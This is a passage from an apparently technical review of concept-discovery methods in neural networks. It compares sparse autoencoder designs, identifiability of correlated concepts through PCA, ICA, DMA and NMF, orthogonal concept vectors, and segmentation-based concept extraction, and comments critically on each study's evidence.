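In their first experiment, Hindupur and colleagues represented six concepts as round clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were spaced 60° apart around the origin, at alternating distances of one and three units. A flat boundary can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one, because the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones. They trained all four kinds of autoencoder on these points, with 128 latents each and a range of sparsity settings, then examined the five latents with the highest F1 scores for one outer and one inner cluster.

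ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 score of 1 for the outer cluster but at most about 0.5 for the inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it is active for the inner cluster and both of its outer neighbours. A flat boundary that included only one neighbour would score 0.67, so the assumption of flat boundaries explains why these autoencoders failed to reach 1 but not why they scored no higher than about 0.5.

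TopK did fairly poorly on both clusters, even though each cluster has its own range of angles. The researchers suspect that its latents varied in quality, since the best one isolated the outer cluster quite well. When they allowed many active latents, TopK reconstructed the points more accurately than the other designs by using two latents as a pair of axes. Two axes describe points in a plane efficiently, but neither isolates a cluster.

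SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1 for both clusters. SpaDE may also divide concepts too finely. When the researchers grouped points by the latents they activated, one of the six clusters split into two.

In the next experiment, the researchers made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and had the same total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. It reached 80% for the six-dimensional cluster at $k=8$, which was far too low for the others. The other three designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions and reached 80% for nearly all of them. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used almost equalled the number of dimensions.

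These artificial clusters have exactly the properties SpaDE was designed to handle, so its success there is not surprising. Two further tests used activations from trained networks. In one, the researchers trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English, and used parts of speech as the reference concepts. SpaDE's best latents matched them perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU had lower scores that peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech. If anything, the comparison favoured the older designs, because the researchers reported the best result from a range of settings for each of those but fixed SpaDE's settings in advance using the artificial clusters.

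The other test used activations from DINOv2, an image network trained without class labels. The pictures came from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. With 200 latents per autoencoder, SpaDE had the highest F1 score in every class and reached 1 for four of them: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump.

In all these tests, the reference concepts exclude one another. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and an Imagenette picture has one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it may matter a great deal for SpaDE. Unlike ReLU's, the amounts SpaDE assigns to concepts always add up to 1, so in a patch that shows both a tyre and asphalt, more of one means less of the other.

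Choosing an encoder to fit the data also requires knowing how the concepts are arranged, but people mostly use automatic discovery when they don't yet know what the concepts are. Running several encoder designs and comparing the results would help, though a concept that only one design returns could be real or a by-product of that design's regions.

### Using several latents together

Zhang and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU and TopK encoders and tested whether groups of latents could make up for the encoders' limits. For each concept, they ranked the latents by F1 score, took the top few, and counted the concept as present only where all of them were active. They applied this method to eight artificial two-dimensional clusters, Imagenette images processed by DINOv3, and sentences from Yelp reviews labelled with one to five stars.

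| Concept | Encoder | F1, one latent | F1, group | Latents in group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surrounded cluster | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded cluster | TopK | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |
| Tench | ReLU | 0.446 | 0.768 | 5 |
| One-star sentences | ReLU | 0.541 | 0.590 | 3 |

The results for the surrounded cluster fit the theory well. These figures come from the best of ten training runs, because the theory concerns what is possible. Zhang and colleagues report that the random starting point could change the scores substantially. The gain for one-star sentences is small, and a group of seven latents is harder to interpret than a single latent.

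Adding a latent to a group can exclude examples of the concept as well as other examples. When very few latents are active at a time, each tends to cover a different part of a concept, so requiring two at once excludes many of the concept's examples. When many are active, each covers a broad area, so many must be combined to isolate the concept. Across the image and text concepts, the best group tended to be larger when more latents were active on average (rank correlation of about 0.8). At similar sparsity, ReLU autoencoders with more latents tended to need smaller groups. The analyst's settings therefore affect whether a concept appears as one latent or is spread over many.

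With the ReLU encoder, 13 of the 15 image and text concepts scored best with a group of latents. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the ReLU and TopK encoders, 12 of the 15 scored best overall with a single TopK latent. For tench, one TopK latent scored 0.98.

### Why TopK looks better in one study than the other

TopK did poorly in the earlier experiments. The two studies agree about clusters in a plane, where a single TopK latent scored only 0.441 on the surrounded cluster, but they differ on image features.

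A single TopK latent can match a concept well because it competes with other latents. Each competitor can add a boundary to the region where the latent is active, so that region can have many sides, whereas a ReLU latent's region has only one. Zhang and colleagues show that this competition can improve or worsen the match. It improves the match if it switches the latent off mainly for examples without the concept, and worsens it if it does so mainly for examples that have it.

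Their TopK encoder also gives each latent its own constant, $b$, so the boundaries between latents don't have to meet at one point. These constants have the same effect as adding one dimension to the data. That helps a lot when the data has two dimensions, but probably much less for DINOv3 features, which already have 768.

Dictionary size and the way each team chose its results are more likely explanations. For the image test, Hindupur and colleagues used 200 latents and selected the autoencoders that reconstructed the activations best. Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 1,536 and 98,304 latents, with many values of $k$, and looked for the highest F1 score. A larger pool of latents is more likely to contain one that happens to fit a class. Zhang and colleagues didn't test SpaDE, so neither study shows how it compares with TopK autoencoders of those sizes.

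Even the best combinations of latents separated the Imagenette classes less well than a flat boundary trained with labels. The boundary reached an F1 score of 0.998 on its own training data, compared with 0.897 for the best TopK combinations and 0.752 for the best ReLU combinations. A method that has the labels should do better, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but the result shows that geometry was not the main obstacle. Half-spaces that isolate these classes exist. Training didn't find them because it rewards good reconstruction with few latents, whether or not those latents match the classes.

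A test on the first letters of words had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, an older Google language model. A linear classifier could read a word's first letter from the model's activations with 95.8% accuracy. For each letter, they found the most selective latent that was active for at least 70% of the words beginning with it. Those words made up at least 70% of what activated the latent in only 5% of cases. The latent for "b" was also active for "getBean" and "listBox", so such a latent is easy to misname.

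A concept can also partly appear when the training data contains no examples of it. When Zhang and colleagues removed all tench pictures before training, combinations of latents learned from the other nine classes still detected tench, with F1 scores of 0.80 for TopK and 0.74 for ReLU. The ReLU combination was correct in 94% of its detections but found only 61% of the tench pictures. A combination that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has a latent devoted to that concept.

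### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

So far each concept has been a cluster, which an input either belongs to or doesn't. Temperature, age and the days of the week don't fit this description, because their values have an order and some are closer together than others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) studies concepts whose values lie along a curve or surface, called a manifold.

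They gave Meta's older Llama 3.1 8B model sentences that differed mainly in one such value, and used PCA to plot the activations. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface on which hue ran in a circle. When they moved an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly. The test shows that these shapes exist, but because each set of sentences varied little else, it does not measure how much of the model's ordinary activity they account for.

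If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a flat boundary can separate any one day from the rest, so a single ReLU latent can represent Wednesday. A boundary that includes both Tuesday and Thursday must also include either Wednesday or all four of the other days, so "days that begin with T" needs at least two latents. No single direction can represent "day of the week", because moving in one direction never leads back to Monday.

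Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent such a loop. In capture, the same small group of latents is active for every day, and their changing activations trace the loop. In shattering, different latents cover nearly separate stretches of the loop, such as one latent per day. In dilution, many latents overlap along the loop, and no small group accounts for all of it.

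They prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose the curve lies in a flat space with $k$ dimensions, and exactly $k$ dictionary directions span that space. An ideal procedure will recover the group if the reconstruction is accurate enough and

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest overlap, measured as the cosine of the angle, between any two directions in the dictionary. For a loop in a plane, $k$ is 2, so no two directions may be closer than about 70°. Seven latents pointing at seven evenly spaced days would be only 51° apart, so a shattered dictionary does not meet the condition. The theorem also describes an ideal procedure and not the quick, one-step encoder of a real autoencoder.

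In a test with 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, TopK autoencoders came closest to capturing the shapes when $k$, the number of active latents, was about 4. They shattered the shapes when $k$ was lower and diluted them when it was higher. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on settings for clusters.

The researchers then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama's activations and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None achieved compact capture. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well past the number of dimensions it occupied, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, most autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The encoder also affected how an autoencoder divided the space around a curve.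 For the days of the week, TopK divided it by angle, while an autoencoder with a standard sparsity penalty used flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' framework predicts.

A concept like this may have no correct number of latents. A dictionary could divide the years into decades or into single years and reconstruct them well either way. The three ocean surfaces that ACE found might also be parts of one continuous range from calm to rough, though nobody has tested this.

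To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues look at which latents are on at the same time. They write $s_i=1$ if latent $i$ is on and $s_i=-1$ if it is off, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Bigr).$$

$h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is on, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ are linked once the others are taken into account. Links should be positive between latents that capture a curve together, because they come on together, and negative between latents that shatter a curve, because each comes on where the others don't. A strong link of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same curve.

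In a small test on nine latents from three known curves, these links grouped the latents correctly. A simpler count of how often one latent is on when another is also worked, but the angle between the latents' directions did not. The method also recovered known curves for temperature, colour and political bias without labels, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers still consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the links.

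### Making separability a goal of training

Another approach is to reward separation directly while learning the concepts. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) does this for detectors that flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data. For example, if an animal classifier receives a photograph of a kitchen, the detector should flag it instead of letting the classifier label it as an animal. The concepts are meant to explain why a detector accepts some pictures and flags others.

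They use "concept separability" in a different sense from the two introduced at the start. It refers to whether accepted and flagged pictures have different concept scores, and it doesn't measure whether one concept can be told apart from another. Their measure is

$$J_{\text{sep}}=\mathrm{tr}\bigl(S_w^{-1}S_b\bigr),$$

where $S_b$ records how far apart the average scores of the two groups are, and $S_w$ records how much the scores vary within each group. The measure is large when the averages are far apart compared with that variation.

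Choi and colleagues extended the concept-learning method of Yeh and colleagues, which searches for concepts with high completeness. They added terms that keep the reconstructed activations and the detector's scores close to the originals, and another that rewards separability. They tested five detectors with an Inception-V3 classifier of 50 kinds of animal, using photographs of places as the unfamiliar pictures. Detection completeness is similar to the earlier completeness measure, but applies to how well the detector tells familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. The table shows the effect of adding the separability term to the other terms.

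| Detector | Relative separability | Detection completeness | Classification completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MSP | 1.892 → 2.756 | 0.947 → 0.960 | 0.994 → 0.984 |
| ODIN | 1.166 → 1.813 | 0.951 → 0.973 | 0.994 → 0.991 |
| Generalized ODIN | 1.461 → 1.835 | 0.951 → 0.971 | 0.995 → 0.990 |
| Energy | 1.266 → 1.839 | 0.965 → 0.943 | 0.993 → 0.980 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.532 → 2.616 | 0.950 → 0.961 | 0.994 → 0.992 |

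Separability rose every time, as expected when training rewards it. Detection completeness improved slightly for four of the five detectors, but classification completeness fell slightly for all five, so the result doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that using all the terms together works best.

The separability figures also need some caution. They measure improvement over concepts learned without any of the added terms, so those original concepts should score zero, but the paper gives them scores between 0.44 and 0.69.

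The original concepts had a classification completeness of at least 0.977 but a detection completeness of only 0.67 to 0.77. They were nearly sufficient to reproduce the classifier's accuracy but left out much of what the detector relied on, even though the classifier and detector worked from the same network.

Rewarding this kind of separability doesn't make the concepts purer. Suppose the scores for "fur" and "grass" are each two units higher on average in accepted pictures than in flagged ones, and vary independently with a variance of 1. Together they give a separability of 4 + 4 = 8, leaving aside the number of pictures. Two blends, "fur plus grass" and "fur minus grass", give the same total. Their averages differ by 4 and 0 respectively, and each has a variance of 2, so their separability is 16/2 + 0 = 8. If the analyst can keep only one concept, "fur plus grass" scores 8 and pure "fur"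 scores 4, so choosing the higher score selects the entangled concept.

Choi and colleagues take each concept's score from the patch that matches it best, so the two totals wouldn't be exactly equal in their method. But the separability term gives no reason to prefer the pure pair. The terms they kept from Yeh and colleagues do, because they reward concepts for being coherent and different from one another.

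Their concepts can still help explain a detector's mistakes. In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph from the set of places "collie", and the Energy detector accepted it. The photograph scored as high as ordinary collie pictures on a concept the researchers named "furry dog skin", and it did show something furry.

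## What happens when concepts nearly always occur together?

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, investigated why ResNet50 had labelled a picture of a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. The concept that contributed most was described with words including "candles", "flame" and "fire", but they found that it responded to very dark images. Photographs of candles tend to be dark, and most photographs of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds too. A network could therefore recognise jack-o'-lanterns by flames, by darkness or by both, and a concept that blends the two can't show which it uses.

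### What it means to recover a concept

Leemann and colleagues argue that a discovery method should be identifiable. This means that if a known number of components generated the data, the method provably recovers each of them. In their setup, a list of $K$ numbers $z$ determines each image, such as how much flame it contains and how dark it is. The network turns the image into a list of activations $e$, and the discovery method returns $K$ directions, which form the rows of a table $M$. The method identifies the components if

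$$Me=PSz\quad\text{for every }z ,$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the list and $S$ only rescales its entries. Each discovered score must therefore follow exactly one component. It doesn't matter if "flame" comes third in the list or in different units, but "flame plus half of darkness" is a failure.

These results all assume that the activations are a linear mixture of the components, $e=Dz$, and that the mixing preserves every component. A concept that forms a loop, like the days of the week, falls outside this framework.

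PCA looks for directions at right angles whose scores are uncorrelated. It recovers the components if they are uncorrelated (for example, darker pictures don't contain more flame on average), have different variances, and lie at right angles in activation space. Leemann and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold in practice.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions, at any angle, whose scores are statistically independent. It recovers the components if they are independent and at most one has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. If darkness and flames are two of the components, for example, independence means that knowing how dark a picture is tells you nothing about the flames in it.

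### Two concepts with a correlation of 0.8

Suppose a network stores "jersey" and "ball" at right angles, each has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Their covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA starts with the direction in which the activations vary most, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which is the sum of the two concepts and has a variance of 1.8. The only direction left is their difference, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with a variance of 0.2. The first direction means "jersey and ball together" and the second means "jersey rather than ball", so neither is one of the original concepts.

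The mistake would be hard to notice. The sum accounts for 90% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.95 with each concept, so an analyst who compared it with labelled pictures of jerseys would probably accept it as "jersey".

When the variances are equal, PCA returns the sum and the difference whether the correlation is 0.01 or 0.8, so a weaker correlation wouldn't help. Unequal variances help only if the correlation is weak. If jerseys had a variance of 4, PCA's first direction would be about 4° from "jersey" at a correlation of 0.1, but 23° from it at 0.8.

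ICA isn't guaranteed to find the jersey and ball concepts either, because they aren't independent. If both have Gaussian distributions, their sum and difference are independent, so ICA could return those instead and still satisfy its independence criterion.

Gaussian concepts cause trouble even when they are unrelated. For two independent ones with a variance of 1, the density of the data is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2},$$

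which depends only on the distance from the centre. The points form a round cloud, and turning both axes by 10° or 45° gives another pair of independent concepts that fits the data equally well. If each concept were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud would be a square, and its sides would show where the axes lie. This is why ICA allows at most one Gaussian component.

### Using pixels to separate concepts

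To deal with correlated concepts, Leemann and colleagues look at which pixels each component affects. They propose two methods, disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) and independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

DMA assumes that, in any one image, a small change in one component affects different pixels from a small change in another. Suppose that "jersey" affects only the players' torsos, "ball" affects only the ball, and the network's two activations are "jersey plus ball" and "jersey minus ball". A saliency map for either activation would show both regions. Adding the two maps cancels the ball, and subtracting one from the other cancels the jersey. DMA searches for combinations like these, whose maps don't overlap, by minimising

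$$\mathcal L(M)=\mathbb E_x\bigl\|\,R(x)R(x)^{\top}-I\,\bigr\|_F^2 .$$

Here $R(x)$ contains one map per discovered concept, with every value made positive and each map rescaled to length one. The loss is zero when no two maps share a pixel. The theorem holds no matter how often jerseys and balls appear together.

The network must also be what Leemann and colleagues call a faithful encoder. It must preserve every component and be unaffected by any change in the pixels that the components could not have caused.

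IMA allows the maps to overlap if they are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. A bar's colour and position can meet this condition even though both affect the same pixels. But IMA also requires at least two images in which the relative strengths of the components' effects differ. To show why, Leemann and colleagues describe a sky made of two components, "left sky" and "right sky", which could just as well be "upper sky" and "lower sky". Strictly speaking, left and right can't be combined to give upper and lower, but they can be combined to give "whole sky" and "left brighter than right". These maps are also orthogonal if both halves respond equally strongly. In an image where the left half responded more strongly, they would no longer be orthogonal, and IMA could reject them.

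### Why NMF needs pure examples

NMF, which describes each image patch as non-negative amounts of a few patterns, requires neither independence nor right angles. Its best-known guarantees rely on every concept having at least one pure example, a patch that shows only that concept. NMF researchers call this condition "separability", yet another meaning of the word. According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), Donoho and Stodden introduced it to the NMF literature in a 2003 paper. Specialists in hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of light at each pixel, already knew it as the pure-pixel assumption. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that in text, it means every topic has some words that no other topic uses.

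In the factorisation $A\approx UV$, each row of $U$ lists the amounts of the $k$ patterns in one patch. Under the definition in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), $U$ is separable if some $k$ of its rows form a table with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If the three patches in the earlier example of stripes and grass were (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) instead, two different pairs of patterns would reproduce them exactly.

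| Patch | Amounts of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Amounts of (3, 1) and (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 and 2 | ½ and ½ |

With the first pair, every patch is a mixture of stripes and grass, while with the second, the first two patches are pure examples. Many other pairs fit, such as (5, 1) and (1, 5), because any two non-negative patterns work if all the patches lie between them. NMF has no unique answer when the concepts never occur separately in the data. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) gives a larger table with the same problem, where one of the solutions uses the table's own columns as patterns.

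One way to get a definite answer is to assume that pure examples exist. Arora and colleagues, in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011), gave an algorithm that finds a factorisation with pure examples, if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the table. Methods of this kind choose their patterns from the data points themselves (*Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, 2020). Here they would return (3, 1) and (1, 3). If every photograph of a zebra in the collection also contained some grass, they would present two mixtures as concepts, and the reconstruction error would still be zero.

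Pure examples don't guarantee that ordinary NMF will find the real patterns. If the real patterns were (3, 1) and (1, 3), NMF could still return (1, 0) and (0, 1), even with pure examples of both. Donoho and Stodden's uniqueness result therefore adds sparsity conditions on the other table, as *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) notes. Requiring both tables to be separable also guarantees uniqueness, but most data sets don't meet that requirement, according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. Later researchers have relaxed it to a condition called "sufficiently scattered".

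Cutting photographs into patches probably makes examples that contain only one concept more common. A jersey and a ball may appear together in nearly every photograph but in few small patches. Cutting can't separate concepts that occupy the same pixels, such as "red" and "vertical" in the drawings of red vertical lines.

### How the methods did on known components

Leemann and colleagues first checked their theorems on simple artificial images. In one set, four bars each occupied their own region. DMA recovered the components perfectly, but IMA failed because all the components had equally strong effects. In the other set, a single bar changed in colour, width and position, and only IMA succeeded.

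They then used Shapes3D, a collection of computer-generated scenes that vary in six ways, including the colour of the floor, the colour of the background and the size of the object. They resampled the scenes so that two of the six components were moderately correlated, and trained four kinds of autoencoder meant to give each component its own axis. The score they used runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each discovered concept predicts exactly one component. They calculated it on scenes without the correlation, so a blend of two components couldn't pass for either one. These are the scores when floor and background colour were correlated:

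| Autoencoder | Its own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

DMA had the highest score here and in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair. The paper's headline improvement of up to 29% is over BetaVAE's own axes, and the improvement over ICA on the same autoencoder is 12%. But the score is an average over all six components, so a small rise can reflect a large change in the two that were correlated.

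When they gradually increased the correlation between Gaussian components, their methods did much better than BetaVAE's own axes up to a correlation of about 0.85, but the advantage disappeared beyond that. They suggest that the autoencoder may have merged the two components, in which case no later analysis of its activations could separate them.

The next test used an eight-class classifier, with the classes determined by four features of the scene. Without correlation, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. With two colours correlated, ICA dropped to 0.311 while DMA scored 0.392. The ranking reversed mainly because ICA lost about half its score, while DMA hardly changed. PCA scored 0.373, a difference from DMA well within the margin of error. At the strongest correlation, ICA recovered to 0.409, with DMA at 0.435. Leemann and colleagues explain that two components that nearly always agree start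 to behave like one, which makes the remaining problem easier.

Finally, they looked for 30 concepts in a ResNet50 classifier of 200 bird species. Nobody knows the true components of bird photographs, so they matched each concept with the annotated attribute, out of 312, that it correlated with best. One of DMA's concepts had white birds at one end and black birds at the other.

| Method | Average correlation with the best-matching attribute |
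|---|---:|
| DMA | 0.559 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.535 |
| ACE | 0.527 |
| PCA | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.390 |

DMA's lead over ConceptSHAP is about as large as the variation between DMA's own runs. Choosing the best of 312 attributes also raises every score. The researchers report that PCA and ICA did little better than random directions, so random directions must score not far below 0.39. They describe this comparison as a first attempt, and it is weak evidence that DMA finds better concepts in real photographs.

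This may be because DMA assumes that each concept affects its own region of the image, whereas dusk changes nearly every pixel in a photograph. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images don't strictly meet their conditions, and that results get worse the further the images depart from them. On photographs of a moving robot arm, DMA or IMA scored highest in only 7 of 12 cases, and no method scored above 0.383. The autoencoders reproduced the arm as a blur, so they may never have stored its position properly.

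### Beards, neckties and right angles

Labels alone don't solve the problem. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has labels for 40 attributes. Two of them, "beard" and "necktie", often occur together because both appear mostly on men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found that CAVs trained separately for such concepts point in similar directions. Moving an activation towards "necktie" may therefore also add facial hair.

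Their remedy is to train all the CAVs together and penalise any pair that isn't at right angles:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^{\top}-I\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of $C$ are the CAVs, so $CC^{\top}$ contains the cosine of the angle between every pair. The first term keeps each CAV pointing towards its own concept, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between this and keeping the CAVs at right angles to each other. If $\alpha$ is very large, the CAVs are at right angles but no longer detect their concepts.

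With a suitable $\alpha$, the CAVs were almost exactly at right angles to each other and, on average, detected the concepts almost as well as before. Detection improved for some concepts, especially "pale skin", and worsened for others, especially "young".

Erogullari and colleagues also tried the new CAVs on an image generator. The original necktie CAV added moustaches and glasses to some faces along with the tie, while the new one added only the tie. The evidence is a few example pictures.

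A second test gives firmer evidence. The researchers printed a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier of blond hair would learn to rely on the timestamp. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the timestamp's original CAV from the activations improved accuracy only slightly on pictures with timestamps, and made the classifier much less accurate on clean ones. Removing the new CAV left it accurate on both.

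But right angles are only correct if the network itself stores the concepts at right angles. Leemann and colleagues measured the true directions in an autoencoder trained on correlated scenes and found that some were not. Suppose a network stores "beard" at (1, 0) and "necktie" at (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. If training turned both by the same amount until they were 90° apart, the "necktie" CAV would be about (0.32, 0.95). In terms of the true directions, this is

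$$1.19\times\text{necktie}-0.40\times\text{beard},$$

so adding a tie would also remove some of the beard. For concepts that the network does store at right angles, the same procedure can undo the effect of the correlation exactly.

Detection scores are unlikely to reveal this error if the test pictures contain the same correlations as the training pictures. Some pairs in CelebA are also linked by more than coincidence. "Smiling" and "high cheekbones" have similar CAVs, but a smile raises the cheeks, so it isn't obvious that a faithful description of the network should make them unrelated. The penalty therefore seems most useful for pairs that an analyst has reason to think are separate, such as a timestamp and a box, and the method lets the analyst give chosen pairs more weight.

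### Do sparse autoencoders isolate known concepts?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested sparse autoencoders on concepts whose correlation they could control. They generated about 382,000 sentences with four known properties: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained the autoencoders on activations from two small, older language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and gradually increased how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data.

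The paper matched each concept to the latent that correlated with it most strongly, then checked that match on sentences where the concepts were unrelated. Linear classifiers trained with labels did much better than the autoencoders until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9. These classifiers and SpaDE, the distance-based design, held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. The sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations, held steady up to 1.0. This is surprising, because the paper also notes that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. In principle, though, a few examples where one concept occurs without the other are enough to tell them apart.

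These results look more encouraging than those on Shapes3D, but the two studies introduced the correlation at different stages. Leemann and colleagues trained the networks themselves on correlated scenes, so the networks could merge the concepts. Mueller and colleagues left the language models unchanged and altered only the autoencoders' training data. Their findings are therefore weak evidence about concepts that nearly always occurred together in a language model's own training data.

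Most latents were informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. Giving a classifier more than about ten of a concept's latents usually helped little. By these measures, changing one latent should affect at most one concept.

To test this prediction, Mueller and colleagues set the best latent for each concept to five times its highest normal value. They used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how much each concept changed. They define selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all the values of the other concepts. The table shows the average selectivity for two levels of correlation in the autoencoder's training data.

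| Autoencoder | Pythia, 0.1 | Pythia, 0.9 | Gemma, 0.1 | Gemma, 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means the side effects added up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. They were spread over seven to nine other values, so each moved a little under half as far as the target on average. Some concepts did much better than average, and TopK was the most selective design in every column.

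The side effects were already large at a correlation of 0.1, and selectivity was higher at 0.9 in four of the six comparisons, so correlation in the autoencoder's training data is not the main cause. One possible cause is that the language models had already learned to associate these concepts from ordinary text. Another is that the latent that detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. When the researchers instead chose latents by their influence on the output, the effects grew but became slightly less selective. The push was also strong, and the researchers didn't report selectivity for weaker ones.

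Mueller and colleagues also changed two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in every case. So the latents didn't interfere with each other, yet each still affected several concepts. They conclude that methods which make directions orthogonal may not be finding independent mechanisms, and that the only way to establish independence is to change one concept and check whether the others change.

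## How does context change what is discovered?

Discovered concepts also depend on context, which here means everything the analyst shows the network along with a concept. Context includes what surrounds each patch, which images the algorithm searches, and which examples it compares a concept with. It also matters whether the analyst later applies the concept to the same kind of image.

### The surroundings of a patch

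ACE feeds the network enlarged, grey-padded pieces of images, which are unlike anything in its training data. Enlarging also removes information about size, because a wheel that filled 2% of one photograph and a wheel that filled half of another reach the network equally large. The grey padding may also affect the network's response. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that compares ACE's concepts with CRAFT's, lists bias from the fill colour among ACE's weaknesses. For example, a lamp post and a door frame might land in the same cluster partly because both are thin and leave a lot of grey around them.

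ICE and MCD avoid this by using whole photographs, but their grid squares don't follow the edges of objects, so the highlighted regions look blocky and can be hard to interpret. In *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduce HU-MCD, a version of MCD intended to produce clean pieces without the grey.

HU-MCD divides each photograph with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects. It uses SAM's finest division and ignores pieces that cover less than 1% of the photograph. It sets the number of clusters to the average number of pieces per photograph, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a number such as ACE's 25.

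The network then processes each piece at its original size and position. The method passes the photograph and a mask marking the piece through the layers together, discarding values that depend only on the area outside the piece. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed this technique for convolutional networks, which calculate each value from a small window of the previous layer.

Windows at the edge of a piece contain both visible and hidden pixels. If the method discarded them all, the piece would shrink at every layer. The original technique pads the edge with averages of nearby visible pixels, but SAM's outlines are so tight that padding could turn a tyre into a uniform blob. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the first layer to the whole photograph and start masking after it. In ResNet50, that layer has a window of 7 × 7 pixels, so each piece includes information from a narrow band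 around it, and HU-MCD reduces the influence of the surroundings without removing it. The method also shrinks any mask that covers more than a quarter of the picture, since a piece of background could otherwise reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

Forty-one people did a matching task like the one in the ICE study, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also said which concepts they recognised and described each of those in one or two words.

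| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Regions matched correctly | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts recognised | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Concepts recognised and described differently from the others | 61% | 38% | 38% |

Each person answered five matching questions per method, so the first row represents 144, 88 and 64 correct answers out of 205. The gap is large even for a study of this size. MCD did worst at matching because its concepts for a class often looked alike, so people could recognise one but not tell it apart from the others.

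However, SAM learned from outlines that people had drawn or approved, so its segments tend to look meaningful even before the network under study is involved. The user study shows that people can tell the concepts apart, but not that the network divides pictures the same way.

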